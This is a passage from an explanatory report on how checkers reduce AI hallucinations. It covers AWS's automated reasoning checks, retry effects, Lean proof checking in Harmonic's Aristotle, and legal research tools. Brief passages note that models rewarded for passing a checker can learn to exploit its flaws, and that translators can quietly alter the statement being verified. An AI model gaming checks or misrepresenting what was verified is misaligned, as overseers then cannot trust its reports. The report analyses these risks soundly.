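The Sonnet judge approved nearly four times as many answers as AWS's checker, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often. The difference in error rate could be chance, because AWS's checker approved only 10 wrong answers. The judge's soundness is lower mainly because it approved more answers. Still, it approved 49 wrong answers, and a bank might accept many more referrals to staff to avoid the extra 39.

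These rates may not hold for real chatbots. An and colleagues warn that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the rules matters too. In a small case study on Ryanair's refund policy, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rules. The number of correct answers confirmed then rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and the number of wrong answers passed fell from two to none. But only 18 of the test answers were wrong, so a checker that passes 10% of wrong answers would have about a 15% chance of passing none of them. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while making their corrections.

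Low coverage also reduces the savings from using the checker. In *Prove It, Part 2*, AWS estimates that checking 100,000 answers a month costs $13.60, compared with $80,000 for human reviewers. If people still had to review every answer the checker did not confirm, they would have about 89,000 left at the test's confirmation rate, and reviewing them would cost about $71,500.

### The filtering formula

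The released error rate depends on three quantities. Let e be the draft error rate, b the false-pass rate (the share of wrong drafts that the checker lets through) and a the false-rejection rate (the share of right drafts that it blocks). A released answer is either a wrong draft that passed, which happens with probability eb, or a right draft that passed, with probability (1−e)(1−a). The sum of the two is the coverage, so:

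released error rate = eb / (eb + (1−e)(1−a))

Suppose e is 30%, b is 5% and a is 10%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 300 are wrong and 15 of those pass, while 700 are right and 630 of those pass. Users get 645 answers, so coverage is 64.5%. Since 15 of the 645 are wrong, the checker cuts the error rate from 30% to 2.3%, but it also blocks 70 right answers.

AWS's test fits the same formula, which gives the 5.6% in the table when e is 33.0%, b is 1.8% and a is 85.1%. Soundness is 1 − eb, so it doesn't count false rejections, and it rises when the drafts improve, even if the checker does nothing. If 1% of a chatbot's drafts were wrong, a checker that approved everything would have 99% soundness.

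The released error rate also depends on how often the drafts are wrong, so a checker's seller can't advertise one rate for all customers. If b and a stayed the same and a chatbot's drafts were wrong less than about 8% of the time, more than 99% of the checker's approvals would be right. The sentence in *Prove It, Part 2* could therefore be true of a good chatbot, although it is false of the dataset it refers to. With the same b and a but a chatbot that was wrong half the time, nearly 11% of approvals would be wrong.

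### Retrying until something passes

When a checker blocks an answer, developers usually have the language model try again, which raises coverage. If every question is equally hard and each try is independent, retrying doesn't change the error rate among released answers. In the example above, each new draft that passes has the same 2.3% chance of being wrong, so the error rate stays at 2.3% as more tries bring coverage close to 100%.

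Real questions differ in difficulty, and this changes the result. Suppose b is still 5% and a is still 10%, but half the questions are easy, with 10% of drafts wrong, and half are hard, with 99% wrong. On the first try, an answer passes the checker for 81.5% of the easy questions but only 5.9% of the hard ones, so the checker in effect filters out most of the hard questions. Retrying produces passing answers to more of them, but 85% of the answers that pass on hard questions are wrong.

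| Tries allowed | Coverage | Right answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Released error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.7% | 41.0% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 48.9% | 5.1% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 50.7% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 72.6% | 53.2% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 57.4% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Every row uses the same language model and checker. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy here is to stop after two tries.

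The more tries an answer needs to pass, the more likely it is to be wrong. In this example, 6% of answers that pass on the first try are wrong, compared with 23% of those that first pass on the second try and 55% on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, derives the same pattern in general form and finds it in measured false-pass rates. A developer could treat late passes with more suspicion or send them to a person.

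Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested retrying on programming problems. Their checker was the short set of unit tests that comes with each problem, and they used a much longer set to find out which passing programs were correct. On one of their two benchmarks, they generated at least 200 programs per problem for most models. Models that were weaker on the first try had a larger share of passing programs that failed the longer tests. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, so no number of retries could close the gap.

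Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each false pass a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even when computing was treated as free, the best number of tries was often below ten. When the penalty was larger than the reward, the best number for some weak models was zero, so it was better not to use them. Most of the effect came from programming problems with poor unit tests, so b also varied from question to question, and retrying gave the models more chances to pass where the checker was weakest. The models in these experiments are now old, and a stronger model would find fewer of the same problems hard, but the arithmetic would still apply to those that remained. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, which they treat as having no false passes, because when b is zero retrying only takes more time.

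Later work has extended the result. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites it as the reason to choose the number of tries carefully, and develops a way to certify how accuracy changes with that number. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) examines systems that write many answers and release the one with the highest score. Their accuracy depends on whether the very top scores belong mostly to right or to wrong answers. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely enough, some wrong answers will eventually score higher than every right answer, and further tries will lower accuracy.

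AWS's product is designed to send the solver's finding back to the language model, which can then add a missing condition or correct a claim when it retries. An and colleagues report that, on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers marked valid from 9% to 46%. The checker itself judged the revised answers, so the increase could come from better answers or from answers that passed because of a gap in the rules.

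A separate experiment in the paper is more informative because it includes 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document. The researchers ran up to ten rounds of revision with several checkers. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the share of all answers approved rose from 42.0% to 99.8%, and the judge eventually approved an answer to each of the 14 unanswerable questions. With AWS's checker, approvals rose from 10.5% to 23.6%, and it approved an answer to one of the 14. The AWS checker's strictness is valuable when a language model can keep revising an answer until it passes, though it looks like a weakness when each answer gets a single try.

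### When the checker shares the writer's blind spots

The formula uses a single false-pass rate, which a developer would normally measure on a test set. But the checker may be unusually bad at catching the errors of the language model in use. In the first example, e is 30%, a is 10% and the measured b is 5%. If a fifth of the language model's errors are mistakes that the checker also makes and always approves, and it passes 5% of the rest, the real false-pass rate is 24%. The released error rate is then 10.3% instead of 2.3%. *Verification Mirage* found that, with medical images, models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

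Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, for the same reason. With one translation, AWS's checker passed 4.8% of the wrong answers. If three translations failed independently, all three would fail on about one wrong answer in 9,000. With three, the checker actually passed 1.8%, or about one in 56. The comparison is rough, but the three translations must share a large part of their errors, perhaps because they all rely on the same faulty rules. Adding language-model judges helped even less. A single Sonnet 4.5 judge passed 35 wrong answers, and a panel of three that had to be unanimous passed 30.

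*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that n tries with correlation ρ between them are equivalent to n / (1 + (n−1)ρ) independent tries. With a correlation of 0.5, three tries are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of tries is equivalent to more than two. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to repeated calls to the same checker.

One checker's errors can also mislead another. Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* that false assurances from a code-analysis tool lowered language models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False alarms never significantly lowered the models' accuracy.

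In *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026), the same model writes and checks the replies of a simulated patient used to test medical chatbots. Llama-3.1-70B plays a patient who may be forgetful, anxious or vague, then checks each reply against the patient's medical record with help from a database of medical terms. If it finds an invented symptom or drug, it explains the error and rewrites the reply. After two failed rewrites, the system substitutes a noncommittal answer. The hallucination rate was 24.2% without a checker, 17.8% with a checker that relied on a prompt alone, and 6.7% with the full version.

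The researchers also tested the full checker on 200 claims that a physician and a nurse had labelled. It missed 8 of 79 fabrications (b = 10.1%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 121 true claims (a = 4.1%). With e at 24.2%, the filtering formula predicts a released error rate of 3.3%, about half of the 6.7% observed. To produce 6.7%, the checker would have had to miss about 22% of fabrications in use. The test's miss rate and the hallucination rate are not strictly comparable, because the test counted single claims while the hallucination rate covers whole replies or conversations, which can contain several. But retrying and shared blind spots would both raise the released error rate above the prediction. In all eight misses, the fabrication involved a type of drug or a part of the body that was also in the patient's record. A patient model that keeps rewriting has more chances to produce an error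 of that kind.

Mansouri and colleagues argue that the remaining errors do not come from a model agreeing with itself. As part of their evidence, they repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-72B in place of Llama and got a rate of 7.1%. This shows that the method works with more than one model, but it is weak evidence about shared blind spots, because Qwen was both writer and checker. A better test would have Llama write and Qwen check, and compare the result with each model checking itself.

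They also report that none of the claims the checker flagged as fabrications reached the medical chatbot, because the system is designed to replace any reply that keeps failing. The 6.7% consists of fabrications that the checker did not flag. A developer could truthfully advertise the zero, but a buyer could not learn from it how many fabrications get through.

Even a checker from another company misses some errors. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations by whether the model repeats the same wrong answer when asked again and by how much probability it assigns to the words. If a model gives the same wrong answer each time with high probability, it passes both consistency and probability checks, and a second model can catch the error only if it has more accurate information on the subject.

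Chauhan gave three models 500 questions that have no known answer. Between 88% and 93% of the replies were confident fabrications. Chauhan then rated the replies with 15 methods, including consistency checks, word probabilities and judgements by other models. A method's score is how often it ranked a good reply above a bad one, and guessing would score 50%. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 methods scored below 50%, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 53%. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o gave only about 47 acceptable replies, but none of the methods was much use.

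A check that works no better than chance passes right and wrong drafts at the same rate, so in the formula b equals 1−a and the released error rate equals e, which is about 91% for GPT-4o on these questions. A stricter threshold releases fewer answers without lowering that rate.

Chauhan recommends identifying such questions before scoring answers, and either declining them or sending them to a search tool. This adds another checker, which judges questions instead of answers and has its own false passes. In Chauhan's test, each question this checker wrongly passed would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of producing a confident fabrication.

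## Harmonic's Aristotle: mathematics checked by a proof program

Mathematics has stronger checkers than most subjects. A program can test every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a wrong step cannot pass just because it sounds plausible. In July 2025, Harmonic, a company in Palo Alto, launched Aristotle, which uses this kind of checking to solve mathematical problems. The company described it as "the only AI model built from the ground up to be hallucination-free". The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Tudor Achim, who limited the promise to "quantitative reasoning domains" but said that there "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations".

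The "model" in this claim is a pipeline. *Aristotle* (2025), Harmonic's technical report, describes three parts: a proof search program guided by a language model with over 200 billion parameters, a series of prompts that get a language model to draft proofs in words, and a solver for plane geometry. Outside geometry, a problem counts as solved only if a proof checker called Lean accepts the proof. In *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Achim said that the part that reasons in words "makes enormous quantities of mistakes". Harmonic's claim can therefore only be about the proofs that Lean accepts.

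### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Achim compares a Lean theorem to the claim that a chess game can get from one position to another. The proof is a list of moves. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks each move against the rules and confirms that the last one reaches the target position. In Lean, the moves are logical steps, such as concluding B from A and "if A then B". A proof can also use any theorem in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean.

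The rules rest on axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an element from any set that isn't empty. Anyone writing a proof can declare more axioms, but a false one makes it possible to prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for missing parts of a proof, and records it as an axiom named sorryAx. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those behind other theorems it uses. If the list contains only standard axioms, the proof has no gaps and no unusual assumptions. Harmonic doesn't count a problem as solved if the proof depends on sorryAx.

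Users have needed this audit. According to *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion that Rute opened in 2025, some published proofs by the language model DeepSeek-Prover V2 exploited a bug in an old version of Lean that filled gaps with "sorry" without warning. Listing the axioms would have exposed these proofs. According to the same discussion, the proofs Harmonic announced at the launch, for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), used a shortcut that runs compiled code and trusts the result instead of having the kernel check the calculation. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed those uses by hand and concluded that they were fine, so the guarantee behind these proofs depended partly on a human reviewer.

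The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that would have let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The second, described in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), worked even against comparator, the strictest checking tool that Lean's guide recommends. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger such a bug. But the guide classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, and training that rewards a model for passing a checker can teach it to exploit the checker's flaws. Even so, false proofs accepted because of kernel bugs appear to be very rare compared with the errors that arise before the kernel runs.

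### From the question to the explanation

A problem stated in words must first be translated into a formal statement. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, but it cannot check that it matches what the user meant. If a mistranslation makes the statement false, no proof will pass, but if it makes the statement easier, a proof can. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) attains a maximum. A correct translation says that some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y. If the translator reverses the order, the statement becomes "for every y there is an x with a value at least as high", which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts this statement, and a prover could prove it at once. If the translator instead omits the condition that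 the set is nonempty, the statement is false and no proof will pass.

For the olympiad, people at Harmonic translated the problems by hand, and the technical report stresses that this was the only human formalisation step. Aristotle solved five of the six problems, but the result doesn't show how well it translates questions. Harmonic's earlier announcement, *One month in*, presents automatic translation as a key capability of the product.

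Some problems also ask for an unknown number. A language model then proposes candidates, and the formal statement includes the proposed answer. If the rest of the statement is right, a wrong guess makes the whole statement false, so no proof of it can pass.

Aristotle next looks for a proof. A language model drafts one in words, splits it into lemmas (smaller statements that lead to the result) and translates those into Lean. The search program then tries to prove them. At each step, its language model receives what remains to be proved and suggests a few lines of Lean. Lean runs them and returns any goals still unproved, and the program concentrates on whichever goal looks hardest. It also tries to prove the opposite of each goal, so that it can abandon false ones. Lemmas it can't prove go back to the drafting stage. In large runs, Harmonic also retrains the model on its own attempts at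 the problem.

The technical report calls the drafting "a noisy process", with gaps in the arguments and errors in the translated lemmas. These errors cannot make the final theorem false, because the target theorem stays the same throughout and a mistranslated lemma either has no proof or is a true statement that may not help. Aristotle's draft for one olympiad problem mixed up sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point. The formal proof kept the draft's main idea and repaired the argument.

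Lean doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle failed to formalise either of two research papers after tens of hours. Coverage also depends on Mathlib, because a problem is much harder to state if the library lacks the necessary definitions.

When a proof passes the kernel and the axiom audit, the user knows that, barring bugs, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The user may also get an explanation in words, which Lean doesn't check. Harmonic argues that the comments in Aristotle's proofs are reliable because they follow the structure of the verified code. But the kernel ignores comments, so a proof with a false comment would still pass.

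*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) shows how a proof written in words can differ from the formal proof. The researchers had a draft proof from ChatGPT and used Aristotle to produce formal proofs of all their results. They later noticed that a function in the draft sometimes sent two different inputs to the same output, which the argument did not allow. Puzzled that the formal proof had nevertheless been completed, they translated it back into words and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked. If they had published the original draft and cited the Lean file as verification, they would have given readers an invalid proof of a true theorem.

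### Erdős problem 124

The best-known dispute over a proof from Aristotle was about which question the proof answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website since 2023, and Google DeepMind maintains Lean versions of many of them. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on problem 124, and within hours it produced a proof that Lean accepted.

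The problem starts with a set of distinct whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. If 1 is subtracted from each base, the reciprocals of the results must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 20 is 9 + 4 + 7.

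If the powers include 1 (any base to the power 0), the proof is short. List all the powers in order of size, with a separate 1 for each base: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list if no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1. Let x be any term. For each base d, the earlier powers are 1, d, d², …, dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is at least x. They add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The reciprocals 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the total over all the bases is at least x − 1, and the criterion holds.

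Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists a second version in which the powers start at a higher exponent, so 1 is not available. The earlier powers of each base then add up to less, and the short proof no longer works because the total can fall short of x − 1 by the number of bases or more.

Erdős had intended the harder version on at least one occasion. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody seems to have noticed this until Aristotle found the proof.

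Mathematicians discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread that Nguyễn opened in 2025. Kevin Buzzard, a prominent advocate of Lean, replied that "before everyone goes crazy" someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was correct, and someone should check the literature for an existing solution. Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. He added that the problem first appeared in a 1996 paper in its harder form, which the proof did not appear to resolve. The easy version came from two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it there.

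Aristotle correctly proved the statement it was given, and Lean correctly checked the proof, but people misleadingly claimed that an AI had solved a problem open for 30 years. Joseph Myers observed in the same discussion that a problem's literal statement can be much easier than the intended one. A proof checker can't detect this difference because it checks the proof only against the literal statement.

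### Erdős problem 728

Five weeks later, Aristotle contributed to a result that mathematicians did accept as a solution. Erdős problem 728 is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! (n factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As worded, the problem has easy answers in which a and b are very large, so a sensible version has to exclude them.

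*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a student, announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument in words, and Aristotle had turned it into a Lean proof. Participants on Bloom's website discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that this was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on. The reply was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. The theorem requires a and b to lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1/2, which rules out the easy answers. It shows that, for any two fixed positive multiples of log n, a + b − n falls between them for infinitely many choices of a, b and n.

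Both of Barreto's proofs passed Lean, so the check could not show which one answered the question. Several people who knew the subject had to work that out. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously by AI" after feedback on a first attempt. He said the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it.

People also had to establish that the result was new. In December 2025 Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. For problem 728 a participant searched the literature and found no earlier solution. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof into ordinary mathematical prose and checked the text by hand, because Lean had verified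 only the formal proof.

### How often translations go wrong

Published error rates for translations into Lean vary with the translator and the kind of mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. It counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models from different families judged that it matched the original. The researchers' own agent, which could use Lean and other tools, produced well-formed translations for 87.2% of the statements but faithful ones for only 57.7%. About a third of its well-formed translations therefore did not satisfy both judges. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because the judges sometimes rejected translations that people considered faithful.

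Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, serving as the judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those it had written itself in a single attempt. It rejected about one in six of the newer models' translations, though some of these may have been faithful.

Feedback from Lean causes part of the problem. The agent could revise a statement until Lean accepted it. This greatly increased the number of well-formed statements, but nearly half of the increase came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. As with Amazon's checks, more tries meant more chances for a wrong answer to pass.

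*LeanSide* (2026) found the same effect in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the system unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) but on 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%). The rate was about eleven times as high on incorrect steps, where an accurate check matters most. In 12 cases a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean cannot accept such a product even as a statement, so the language model corrected the slip, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

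Repairs of this kind are useful in a proof because they leave the theorem unchanged. Aristotle replaced the faulty function in ChatGPT's draft, and the researchers got a valid proof of the same theorem. Repairing a statement is harmful because if a translator repairs a student's claim, the checker tests a different claim from the one the student made.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses proofs to detect mistranslations. If a problem has only one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. The researchers translated competition problems with both correct and incorrect answers and ran two provers on them. Lean accepted a proof for 46% of the statements and proofs of two answers for 5.4%, so nearly 12% of the statements with an accepted proof were provably mistranslated. The real share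 is likely higher, because a translation can make a problem too easy and still allow only one answer. Two language models reviewed the flagged statements and both rated 17 of them faithful, but they changed their verdicts when told that two answers had passed.

Because Aristotle can disprove statements, it also exposes bad translations. In *Euclean* (2026), researchers gave it 100 geometry problems that their own software had translated. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The researchers apparently excluded the other 56 because the statements were false or trivial.

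Established benchmarks contain such errors too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in a widely used set of competition problems, along with others that left out part of the question or added a helpful assumption. A prover that solves an overly simplified version gets full credit. Harmonic had found similar errors earlier and released a corrected version of the benchmark, fixing several statements that had become trivial or impossible to prove in Lean.

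### Fixing the statement in advance

The usual safeguard is to settle the statement before any AI tries to prove it. With comparator, a trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the same theorem as the one in the file. This prevents a prover from changing the statement or adding an axiom unnoticed. It doesn't catch mistakes the trusted person makes in that file, which Lean's guide lists among the remaining risks.

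Public leaderboards now work this way. Lean's leaderboard uses comparator to verify solutions and accepts new problems only after a careful review. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems that Bloom selected. Google DeepMind's collection already had Lean versions of 50, and Epoch AI used an AI to translate the other 18. The new translations had passed an initial review when the benchmark appeared in September 2026, but Epoch AI warned that errors might remain and was looking for more experts to check them.

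This strictness reduces coverage. Five models each attempted every problem once, for 340 attempts in all. Two attempts, both by GPT-6 Astra, produced a verified result, and the rest ran out of budget. Lean proofs are hard to produce partly because Lean requires far more detail than mathematicians do. When an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof in words took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from first principles a result that the 18-page version could cite.

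### Whether the claim holds

Vlad Tenev, Harmonic's co-founder and chairman, acknowledged the main limitation on *The Cognitive Revolution*. He said that a proof that passes Lean needs no human verification, provided there is no bug in the kernel "or how you've set up the statement". The launch announcement did not include this caveat.

When a competent person has written or checked the formal statement, Lean gives a very strong guarantee. It excludes invalid steps, hidden gaps and invented lemmas, the usual faults in language models' proofs. In the filtering formula used for Amazon's checks, the false-pass rate for these errors is close to zero. The rate is close to 100% for a mistranslated question that happens to be provable, because Lean accepts any valid proof. If the user asks in ordinary language and Aristotle translates the question, the error rate among released answers can therefore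 be well above zero even though every proof is valid.

Some of these remaining errors deserve to be called hallucinations. If a system replaces the user's question with an easier one and presents the proof as an answer to the original, it has made a plausible false statement. Its output also conflicts with the input, which *HalluLens* defines as an intrinsic hallucination. In Problem 124, however, Aristotle proved the statement it was given, which matched what Erdős had published in 1997, so the mistake was in the human record.

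Achim's restriction to "quantitative reasoning domains" does not exclude mistranslation, which occurs within mathematics. It does exclude requests like the one the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, gave Aristotle to prove that "all is love". Aristotle declined on the grounds that the claim was philosophical. Tenev said that the first version would have built a formal theory around the phrase and returned a correct proof. Lean would have accepted that proof because it would have followed from whatever definitions of "all" and "love" the system had chosen.

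The guarantee is worth more to a user who can read Lean. In *LeanMarathon*, the formal version of one research paper took 8,513 lines. A reader who knows Lean can rely on the kernel to check nearly all of them and examine only the main theorem and the definitions it uses. Someone who can't read Lean has to trust the translation into Lean, which Harmonic's guarantee doesn't cover.

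## Legal research tools sold as "hallucination-free"

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but checks on legal answers are much weaker. A database can confirm that a cited case exists. Someone still has to read the case to find out whether it supports the statement it is cited for.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had cited cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. Legal publishers were then releasing AI research tools built on their own databases and advertising them as much safer. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

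In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected these claims and tested three of the products. The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, first published their results in May 2024, so the error rates describe products that are now old, though the argument about what the companies had promised is still current.

### How the tools use a database

The tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which has two main steps:

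1. A search program looks through the database for documents relevant to the user's question, by matching keywords or by comparing meanings, and selects a few.
2. The language model receives the question together with text from those documents, and writes an answer based on them.

Suppose a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that outlawed school segregation. A closed-book model must rely on what it learned in training. That will probably be enough for a famous case, but for an obscure one the model may produce a plausible wrong year. A model with RAG can copy the year from the case's record.

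Retrieval happens before the language model writes, so it isn't a checker. It can improve the drafts but can't block a bad one. LexisNexis adds a checker afterwards, which looks up each citation in the company's database and hyperlinks those it can validate. This resembles the code generator's checker, which confirms that every function exists. Each applies a definite rule that misses most kinds of error.

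The search can find the wrong documents. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's assistant, to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. A search can also find a document on the right subject that doesn't apply, because it comes from another jurisdiction or because a later court overruled it. This may not be clear from the document's wording.

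The language model can also misread a good document. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised users' intellectual property in the virtual world Second Life, but in the passage it cited, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which ran Second Life. According to another answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

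The citation check may even make errors harder to find. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues often saw its tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written the text and leaves out any with a red flag. If so, the checker removed the citation but left the false statement in place, and the lawyer lost the easiest way to discover the error.

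### The test of 202 questions

Magesh and colleagues registered their questions publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions to suit the results. There were four types:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from practice bar exams
- 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels

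*HalluHard*, a later benchmark, reuses some of these questions.

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents to search.

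They graded the responses by hand, first for correctness and then for groundedness. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct. It is *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, and *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. It is *ungrounded* if it cites nothing.

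A response counted as a hallucination if it was misgrounded or contained any false statement. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers counted as accurate.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

These legal tools all hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but some of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

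AI-Assisted Research appeared to run on GPT-4, so comparing it with GPT-4 alone comes close to testing one language model with and without a legal database. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite cases. Instructions that discourage abstention can raise the error rate sharply, as they did for GPT-5-mini in the experiment described earlier, so the comparison may overstate the legal tools' advantage.

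The choice of denominator again determines which product looks best. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both hallucinated on 17% of all questions. If incomplete responses are excluded, the rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law. The AA-Omniscience formula, which divides hallucinations by all responses that weren't accurate, would give Practical Law clearly the lowest rate, at about 22%, against 49% for Lexis+ AI and 57% for Westlaw, even though Practical Law answered only one question in five accurately.

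Answer length also matters, because a single false statement failed a response. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors had occurred at a constant rate per word, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The tools also hallucinated for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. These shares are partly guesswork, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the language model had received.

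Counting Amazon's checks or Lean as part of the model lowers its error rate because they catch mistakes, but a search program can add mistakes. If it supplies an overruled case and the language model summarises the case accurately, the model has not contradicted its input, but the user still gets law that is no longer valid. Magesh and colleagues deliberately graded search and writing together, so they called such an answer misgrounded, even though many computer scientists would call it grounded.

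Grading legal answers takes judgement. A fourth person regraded 48 responses and reached the same verdict on 85% of them. The 15% disagreement is nearly as large as the hallucination rate of the better tools, so small differences between products mean little. The researchers later rechecked every response they had marked as a hallucination and got nearly identical results. Grading errors are very unlikely to account for almost all of a 17% hallucination rate, let alone a 33% one.

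### What a real citation guarantees

LexisNexis replied that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, explained in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* that "linked" means the user can open and review the source. A missing link is a sign that LexisNexis could not validate the citation, and the product tells users this.

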